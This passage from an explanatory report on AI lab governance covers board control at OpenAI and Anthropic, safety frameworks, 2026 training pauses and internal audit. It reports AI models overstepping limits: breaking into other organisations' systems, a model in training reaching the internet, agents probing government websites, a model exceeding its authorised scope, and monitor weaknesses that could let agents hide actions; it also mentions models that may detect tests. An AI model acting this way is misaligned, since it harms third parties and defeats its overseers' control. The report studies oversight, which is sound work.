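- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not also directors of the company.

The rule on safety and security goes well beyond Delaware's statute because it gives the company's directors a single aim instead of having them balance interests. They could not cite profit in favour of an unsafe launch. The attorneys general also have a continuing interest in whether OpenAI keeps to these terms, which gives the public a representative of sorts.

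The Foundation's control over the company is weak because the two boards overlap. When the restructuring closed, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. For the Foundation to overrule the company, most of them would have had to overrule a board they sat on themselves. Two directors who serve only the Foundation can ask awkward questions, but they can't outvote the others.

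The committee's authority before a model is released is also uncertain. The strongest measure listed in the conditions is halting a release. It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run or withdraw a model that OpenAI's own researchers had already begun using.

Technical knowledge can make such powers easier to use, because a director who understands an evaluation doesn't need an executive to interpret it. In September 2026, OpenAI appointed someone with that knowledge, Paul Christiano. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, and was one of the first five members of Anthropic's trust.

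### Who owns and who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the trust to act in extreme cases, such as a decision about whether a model is too dangerous to deploy, and did not expect it to intervene in everyday business.

The trust has overseen a listed company since 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company priced about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set earlier that month. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering (IPO) on record, and six technology companies bought another $26 billion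 of stock privately. The outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed the first day at just over $97, up 17%.

Buyers of Anthropic's stock got a financial stake but very little control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing American companies must make before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

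| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (a single share) | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes "Class T" directors | No |
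| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. Its seven controllers are chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. This gives public investors influence only in narrow circumstances, because seven people can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains or leaves.

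Unlike the trustees, the founders have a lot of money at stake. Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven founders, including some options, worth roughly $140 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their financial incentive but would still leave each of them with billions.

The board has seven seats. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, based on an early copy of the filing, reports that the trust fills four and the general stockholders fill three. Those three were for the Amodeis and a director whom Anthropic had not yet named. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so they choose all three.

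According to La Nación, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but it can neither install nor remove that fourth director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The trust therefore nominally holds a majority of the seats but can rely on only three directors.

The trust's power helped create this limit. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board, and controlled companies don't need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

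### Who could replace Anthropic's chief executive?

According to NDTV Profit, the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, so it has to work through the board. If all seven seats are full, a dismissal takes a simple majority, and directors vote with whoever chose them, the trust could dismiss him with the votes of four directors it had chosen.

| Coalition | Votes | Can it replace the chief executive? |
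|---|---|---|
| The trust's three directors | 3 | No |
| The trust's three and the seventh director | 4 | Yes |
| The founders' three directors | 3 | No |
| The founders' three and the seventh director | 4 | Yes |
| The trust's three and the founders' three | 6 | Yes |
| Public investors alone | 0 | No |

If the members of each bloc vote together, winning a vote takes any two of the three blocs. The seventh director therefore has as much voting power as the trust's three directors combined.

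A majority on Anthropic's seven-member board takes four votes. Five possible majorities exclude both Amodeis, and four of those include the third director whom the founders chose. The fifth consists of the trust's three directors and the one remaining director. If Dario Amodei stayed out of a vote on his own job, the trust's three would still be only half of the remaining six. Directors may not vote with whoever chose them, however, because they are free to use their own judgement.

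Changing the board first probably wouldn't give the trust a majority. The trust can replace any of its three directors with someone more willing to act, but it would still lack a fourth vote. To replace the seventh director, it needs the nominating committee's cooperation. Boards usually appoint their own committees, so changing that committee would normally take a board majority, which the trust lacks unless the seventh director already agrees with it. Gadinis also warns that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

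The founders could also turn against one of their own. Four of the seven could use the Class F share to elect three different directors, who would need the support of either the seventh director or the trust's three. This is probably the easiest route to a lasting change, since much of the company's leadership would support it. But the founders have worked together for years, and they might not share the trustees' concern about a particular danger.

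A vacancy would weaken the trust's position. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post published on 7 October, found that one of the four trust seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If one of the trust's three directors left under the new arrangement, the other two and the seventh director would have only three votes out of six. The trust would then have no way to force a dismissal that the founders opposed until it filled the seat.

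### Could the founders and employees overrule the trust?

The filing leads thezvi to the stronger conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They can't do this in an ordinary stockholder vote, because the Class F share carries no vote in electing the trust's directors. His claim must depend on some special procedure, most likely one involving the employees' Class E shares. Employees receive these almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

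It is plausible but unconfirmed that Class F and Class E holders can jointly change the trust's powers. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explains that Class E shares vote on specified protections, and Libnanews notes that the trust's powers have their own rules for amendment. A joint vote would be consistent with both descriptions. But Anthropic's summary of its share classes mentions only "certain limited matters" for Class E and doesn't connect them with the trust.

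People have argued about stockholders' power to override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since the company first described it. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experimental design, and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an AI Lab Watch post, objected that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength while the details stayed secret, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

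The company's charter proved more favourable to the trust than its critics had expected. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a reading of the 2024 version, found that the trust's special stock would last until the trust chose to convert it. In the September 2026 version, loops also found no stockholder override, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public in October, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might commit the trust to appointing directors in particular ways.

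If thezvi is right, Anthropic's trust can oppose the founders or the employees, but perhaps not both at once. OpenAI's board faced both in 2023, when most of the leadership and nearly all the employees opposed it. They had to threaten to leave to get their way, while their counterparts at Anthropic might be able to win under the company's existing rules.

### Who has the last word at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

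The other large American developers have no body comparable to the trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Page and Brin could replace Alphabet's chief executive over a safety dispute, but the company's legal structure does not oblige them to consider doing so.

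At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds about 60% of the votes, so he can remove the directors who could dismiss him. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions, and The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's IPO concentrated power with Musk. xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, and the public found out more than a year later.

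*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share classes with those that protect Zuckerberg and Musk. Public investors can't outvote the founders at any of the three companies. Musk and Zuckerberg don't need anyone's agreement, but Dario Amodei needs at least three other founders to agree on how to direct the Class F share. He also needs the support of a board on which his side has three certain votes out of seven.

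### Power on paper and power in a crisis

OpenAI's directors had enough votes to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but they lacked a successor the staff would accept, evidence they were willing to publish, and a way to stop Microsoft from hiring the staff. Anthropic's trust would need all three, as well as the seventh director.

Staff equity would again be a problem. The Tech Portal reports that employees who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Until about May 2027, a dismissal that sank the share price would therefore cost employees money before they could sell most of their shares. After that, they would still have a large stake but would have less to lose by leaving.

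Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock at the offer price and also sell it computing. Either could offer jobs to a dismissed chief executive and his colleagues, as Microsoft did. Anthropic has more cash than OpenAI had, which would help its board hold out. At the end of September, before the IPO, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and owed $69.8 billion within the next 12 months under its contracts for computing and other purchases. It could pay those bills through a long pause in releases. But its total commitments are about $895 billion, so it couldn't go many years without revenue growth.

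Amodei made a similar argument on the day of the IPO. In a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and said that its stronger finances would help it resist pressure. The founders' voting control protects such a promise from impatient investors, but it also makes the promise hard to enforce if the founders change their minds.

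The trustees would also have to know that something was wrong in time to act. According to loops, they are entitled to advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a specialist in national security. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be well qualified to tell when a chief executive is misleading them, but less able to spot a misleading evaluation. Gadinis hopes the stock market listing will help, because investors and regulators will ask questions that a private company could ignore.

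New directors also need time to learn how a company works. If transformative AI is ten years away, the trustees can replace all the directors they appoint several times and learn from each choice. If it arrives in 2027, the directors already in place will probably make the decisions, and the trust's most useful work would be to prepare by agreeing on an emergency successor, deciding what evidence it would publish, and finding out where the seventh director stands. The trustees could do all of this within weeks, without a new charter, if they treated it as urgent, but in 2026 they left a board seat empty for at least four months.

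## Do companies keep their safety commitments when keeping them is costly?

Directors and trustees who can't judge an evaluation can still ask whether the company followed its own rules, the most detailed of which are in its safety framework. A framework barely constrains a company while all its models stay below the thresholds, so for years nobody could tell how companies would behave once a framework did constrain them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on new models, and an OpenAI model crossed the highest threshold in the company's framework.

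### From a threshold to a decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests with preset cut-off scores before a release. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask human experts to test it more deeply. The group can also weigh evidence other than the scores, which helps it catch a dangerous model that scored low but also lets it explain away a high score.

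If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the risk that remains. The group judges whether the protections are enough and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders.

GPT-6 Astra went through this process for cybersecurity. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

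In later tests, Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the problems might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. On 1 September, OpenAI designated the model Critical.

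The safeguards had to cover both people misusing Astra and Astra acting without authorisation. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

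Whether a model can be released depends on that phrase, and the framework attaches no number to it. Astra itself still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the hostile requests, although OpenAI has further protections, such as classifiers that watch for misuse. Staff are supposed to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but OpenAI's announcement gave only the results, so readers could not tell how narrowly Astra had passed.

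OpenAI also seems to have worked out the Critical level's requirements while preparing the release. The framework gives examples of adequate safeguards only for the High level, and in 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 28 September 2026, almost four weeks after the designation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for safety practices in training as still in preparation.

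OpenAI's commitment to halt development applies once a model reaches Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI had announced only that it could not rule this out for Astra, so the commitment did not yet require all work to stop. By the time OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it considered the safeguards good enough, so the halt never applied to the whole project, although parts of it stopped for weeks.

### Who can overrule the safety advisers?

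At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they name makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The board can reverse a decision afterwards.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July assessment of nine companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends that OpenAI remove this power to override the group. One argument for keeping it is that the board can dismiss a chief executive who makes a reckless decision, whereas a committee of advisers may have nobody clearly responsible for its mistakes. Leaders can also use the power to stop a release that the group has approved. But advisers who depend on the leaders for reappointment may hesitate to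 oppose them. The framework lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material, so leaders would find it hard to hide an override from staff.

Anthropic's 2024 policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy a model that might have crossed a threshold, but they had to share their reasoning with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying it. The board approved changes to the policy and only had to consult the trust about them.

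Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, several internal councils may review a plan for dealing with a dangerous capability. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which of the company's bodies could halt a deployment independently of the executives. So at all three companies, an executive who wants to go ahead can probably do so unless the board intervenes.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

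In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its ability to make them safe. The pledge was never absolute. The 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

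Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also thought a single company might be unable to achieve the old policy's strictest safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits it to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

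Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called this kind of change a "moving goalpost". They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on competitors. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. A pledge that applies only to a company with a clear lead will seldom apply, because the lead changes hands quickly. thezvi describes Anthropic as struggling against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, but thinks Anthropic has clearly had the best product since Claude Opus 5.5. Companies also keep their newest models secret for weeks or months, so the leader may not know it is leading.

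Anthropic's argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, one company's refusal to release its own may achieve little. But a rival's poor security doesn't make a company's own training runs any less dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a model in training. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to about 7.8%, so stopping removes nearly all the risk that this developer was adding. Stopping could still backfire if it led the others to speed up, or if the company lost the money and influence it would have used to make AI safer.

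OpenAI has a narrower clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
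- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

Two companies that both followed this clause could not keep lowering their safety standards indefinitely in response to each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. Both could still lower their standards to just above those of a third company that had no such rule. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra in August and September.

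A second provision lets rivals' behaviour influence OpenAI's safety decisions less publicly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk other companies' models already pose. A dangerous release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate without a formal change to its requirements. The public might learn of this only if OpenAI mentioned it when explaining its decision.

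Since then, company leaders have asked for restraint that binds everyone. In September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. thezvi reads its stock market filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone because slowing down does no good unless the whole industry takes part. Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. After telling investors this, its board would find a long pause hard to explain.

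OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have also supported the option of slowing or pausing. The Future of Life Institute objects that these calls depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone can verify. Nobody had defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

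A conditional promise needs a way to compare companies, which is hard to find. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), OpenAI has proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare across companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI published also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

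### What the companies stopped in 2026

During the summer, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models, models from both companies got into other organisations' computer systems. The decisions below came in the months around and after those incidents.

| Decision | Duration | Trigger | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of models meant for release | Two weeks in summer; largest run on hold until 28 August | Hugging Face break-in, then concern about Astra | In part |
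| OpenAI limits access to Astra's cyber capabilities | From 3 September | Critical designation | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training gained internet access | Only for the run concerned |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Internal test results | Perhaps |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses some training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Apparently, break-ins during evaluations | Apparently not |
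| Anthropic delays the first stage of training for new models | Six weeks | Not disclosed | Unclear |

OpenAI's announcements of these decisions mostly use "we" and do not name the person or body that decided. Under its framework, the chief executive or a delegate would normally make the decision. Outsiders can't tell from the announcements whether the board's Safety and Security Committee ordered a stop, approved one, or heard about it afterwards.

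**The summer pause.** According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's first restrictions came on 20 July, when it stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models intended for release. Some smaller training runs continued, as did OpenAI's products and much of its research.

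The framework required extra safeguards for Astra once OpenAI suspected that it was Critical, but it did not clearly require the wider pause after the break-in. OpenAI has promised only that, if safeguards seem to be failing, it will check the evidence and review whether they are sufficient. In August, the company wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time. OpenAI said the pause came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Pachocki told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing across companies and countries.

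**Limits on Astra.** Astra's release is the clearest case of a company following a written rule. OpenAI's framework required adequate safeguards before the company deployed a Critical model, and it lists restricting access to trusted people as one option. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* (2026) notes that no earlier OpenAI model had triggered these requirements. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers while promising the model to paying ChatGPT customers within days.

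The rule caused OpenAI some delay and inconvenience but did not stop it from releasing Astra. The release began only 27 days after the first warning about Astra. OpenAI also told customers that the new monitoring might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

**The September pause.** The monitoring procedure OpenAI adopted over the summer applied directly to the escape of 20 September. Staff are expected to pause the activity that caused a serious alarm if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This covered the run in question, but OpenAI went well beyond it by stopping all training and internal use of its most capable models. In September, the Associated Press gave a different account of the trigger, linking the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

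According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some agents reached the live internet through unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI fixed these problems and tightened its network restrictions. It reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

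OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training at the start of the month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

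During the pause, OpenAI published its early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It wrote that a company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called a full safety case an "aspirational north star". OpenAI therefore based its decision to resume on standards it was still developing.

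The two pauses took up about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, so OpenAI was not running much of its most valuable training for about a third of that period. InfoCom reports that OpenAI later described its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other companies were applying comparable standards.

Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

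The framework requires protection against a misaligned model as well as against malicious users, so the test results gave OpenAI a reason under its own rules to delay. They did not force it to shelve the release, because OpenAI could have tried to argue that monitoring and restricted permissions made up for the model's behaviour. The decision left Anthropic with what thezvi considered clearly the best product on the market, at least until OpenAI's next version. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so some of the sales OpenAI gave up might have led to complaints.

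On 31 August, a month after disclosing the break-ins by its own models, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By then it had dropped its pledge to pause, at least for times when it had no significant lead, so it probably did more than its policy required. Halting the evaluations also had a safety downside, because those tests are one way to find out how dangerous a model is.

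Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by six weeks for its new frontier models. According to InfoCom, it told TechCrunch that it had made this decision independently of any safety incidents. If so, this is a rare case of a company slowing down without an accident to explain it, and Anthropic accepted a delay by itself while telling investors that a real slowdown had to include everyone. But outsiders don't know what evidence prompted the delay or whether it affected any product's release date.

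### Did governance work, or did companies act only after public incidents?

Someone who thinks governance worked can point first to Astra. OpenAI wrote the threshold in 2025, tested the model against it and added safeguards before release. The September pause began on the day of the escape, and GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller example from July. Employees using a model built for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests before trying again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) presented the summer pause as evidence that the company would keep its commitment to slow down or stop when necessary.

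The summer pause is also the best evidence for the sceptics. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident indicates that OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Before then, OpenAI was not monitoring every training run and test in which its models used tools. It extended the monitoring and tightened its isolation rules only after another company was harmed.

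In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet. Companies may also narrow the promises they make under public pressure once that pressure eases. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but researchers found the programme he announced in November much narrower.

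Each reading seems right about part of the year. In July, OpenAI acted late, but in September it caught the escape with monitoring it had expanded after the break-in, and it stopped training before the public knew that anything was wrong. The July incident apparently made the company better able to stop itself. That is encouraging if the early accidents are mild and there is time to learn from them. It is much less encouraging if transformative AI arrives in 2027, since the company may get few chances to learn and the next failure could be far worse than a break-in.

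These decisions are weak evidence of how a company would handle a long pause. The longest known delay was six weeks, and in each of its pauses, OpenAI had a fairly clear engineering problem to fix. A commitment to stop would be much harder to keep if researchers did not understand why a model was misbehaving and could not predict when they would. The pledge Anthropic removed covered roughly that situation, in which a company can't make its model safe and its rivals are still developing theirs.

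The public record also probably makes the companies look better than they are, because they choose which pauses to announce and when. OpenAI disclosed its return to training three weeks after it happened. If managers at any of these companies saw an alarming test result in 2026 and let the run continue, there may be no public record of it.

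## Who checks that a company follows its own safety rules?

A manager who lets a training run continue after an alarming test result leaves evidence in logs, messages and minutes. That evidence is of little use unless someone independent of the manager reads it and can take it to the board. Banks and many other businesses organise this oversight using the "three lines of defence" model.

### The three lines of defence

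The first line is the people who run the business and are responsible for its risks, such as a bank's lending staff. The second is a risk function that advises and monitors them and challenges their decisions. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would fill each role at an AI company.

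| Line | Task | Who does it at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | Build models and products, and manage their risks | Research and product leads, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer |
| Risk function | Advise the risk owners and challenge them | Risk, legal and compliance staff, under a chief risk officer |
| Internal audit | Check both and report to the board | Auditors, under a chief audit executive |

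The model dates from around 2000 and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used it. But Schuett found no good study of whether the whole model reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In one survey of German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, although managers' impressions are a weak measure of risk.

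Critics of the model say that risk staff often lack the expertise to challenge the people who make the money, or work so closely with them that they adopt the same appetite for risk. Having several layers of control can also lead each person to assume someone else is responsible.

A developer's safety researchers don't fit neatly into the table. Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid giving them the risk function's duties, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Researchers who build a safeguard are also managing a risk themselves, and would be judging their own work if they decided whether the safeguard was good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a risk function because it reviews other people's evidence. It is not internal audit, because it answers to the executives rather than the board.

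Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so the board needs a separate source. Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. OpenAI's board had no chief audit executive when, by Helen Toner's account, Sam Altman gave directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Schuett does not claim that an auditor would have changed what happened in 2023.

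Auditors could also look for weaknesses in a developer's tests. Staff may never have tested for a particular capability, or their results may not predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. Researchers who want to launch the model may play down a bad result. A capable model might behave well only because it has detected the test.

Schuett expects internal audit to slow some decisions and warns that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors. There are also few people who know both auditing and AI.

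### How to set up an audit team

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work into three levels:

- A model-level audit examines whether tests for dangerous capabilities are accurate and whether safeguards work under attack. It is the most direct check, but the findings go out of date quickly and the work can delay a release.
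- A system-level audit examines the surrounding controls, such as access to unreleased models, monitoring and incident response.
- A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, what they know and whether they follow the company's rules. It is the cheapest, and its findings last longest.

No level of audit is enough by itself. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, and an auditor who read only those might have judged its governance sound. But Equifax had failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. At OpenAI, a system-level audit would have had the best chance of discovering, before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring every run in which its models used tools.

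A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors know the company and can examine secrets without taking them off the premises, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it has to learn how the company works, needs access to very sensitive material, and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed. Companies can also change the arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

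The choice depends partly on timelines. A developer that expects transformative AI in 2027 would do better to appoint an audit chief now and borrow specialists, while one that expects to have ten years could build a team that knows its systems well.

Whatever the arrangement, the auditors' pay shouldn't depend on launches, and engineers who join the audit team shouldn't audit controls they recently designed. The board should approve the audit plan and receive the findings directly. At OpenAI, a natural recipient would be the Safety and Security Committee, whose chair doesn't sit on the company's own board.

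How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the company lets them see. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, procedures show how it plans to do it, and interviews and incident records show what staff do in practice. For some questions, auditors also need test results, system logs or the model itself. Professional standards distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires enough evidence for a firm conclusion, from the weaker "limited assurance". An auditor who can't see technical evidence should offer only limited assurance on technical questions. Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by letting auditors inspect the most sensitive material in a closed environment where they can't copy anything.

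Speed is a harder problem. Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so a review that started on the day of the warning would have finished after the launch. Auditors would have to examine the release process before a dangerous model enters it, and use automated checks for anything that changes from week to week.

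### What an auditor would examine in a release decision

Suppose OpenAI released a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. To check whether the release followed the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal auditors could combine the framework's requirements with the kinds of evidence that Gomez and colleagues list.

| Question | Evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff test for dangerous capabilities rigorously enough? | Raw results, test scripts and a list of the tools the model had | Testers gave the model weaker tools than an attacker would have |
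| Did staff test the safeguards on the version that customers received? | Digital fingerprints of both versions, and a log of changes | An engineer altered the model after the last test |
| Did the Safety Advisory Group see the important evidence? | The group's papers, full reports from hostile testing, and interviews | A serious successful attack was missing from the papers |
| Did the right person make the decision? | The recommendation, the approval and the minutes | A manager without delegated authority approved the launch |
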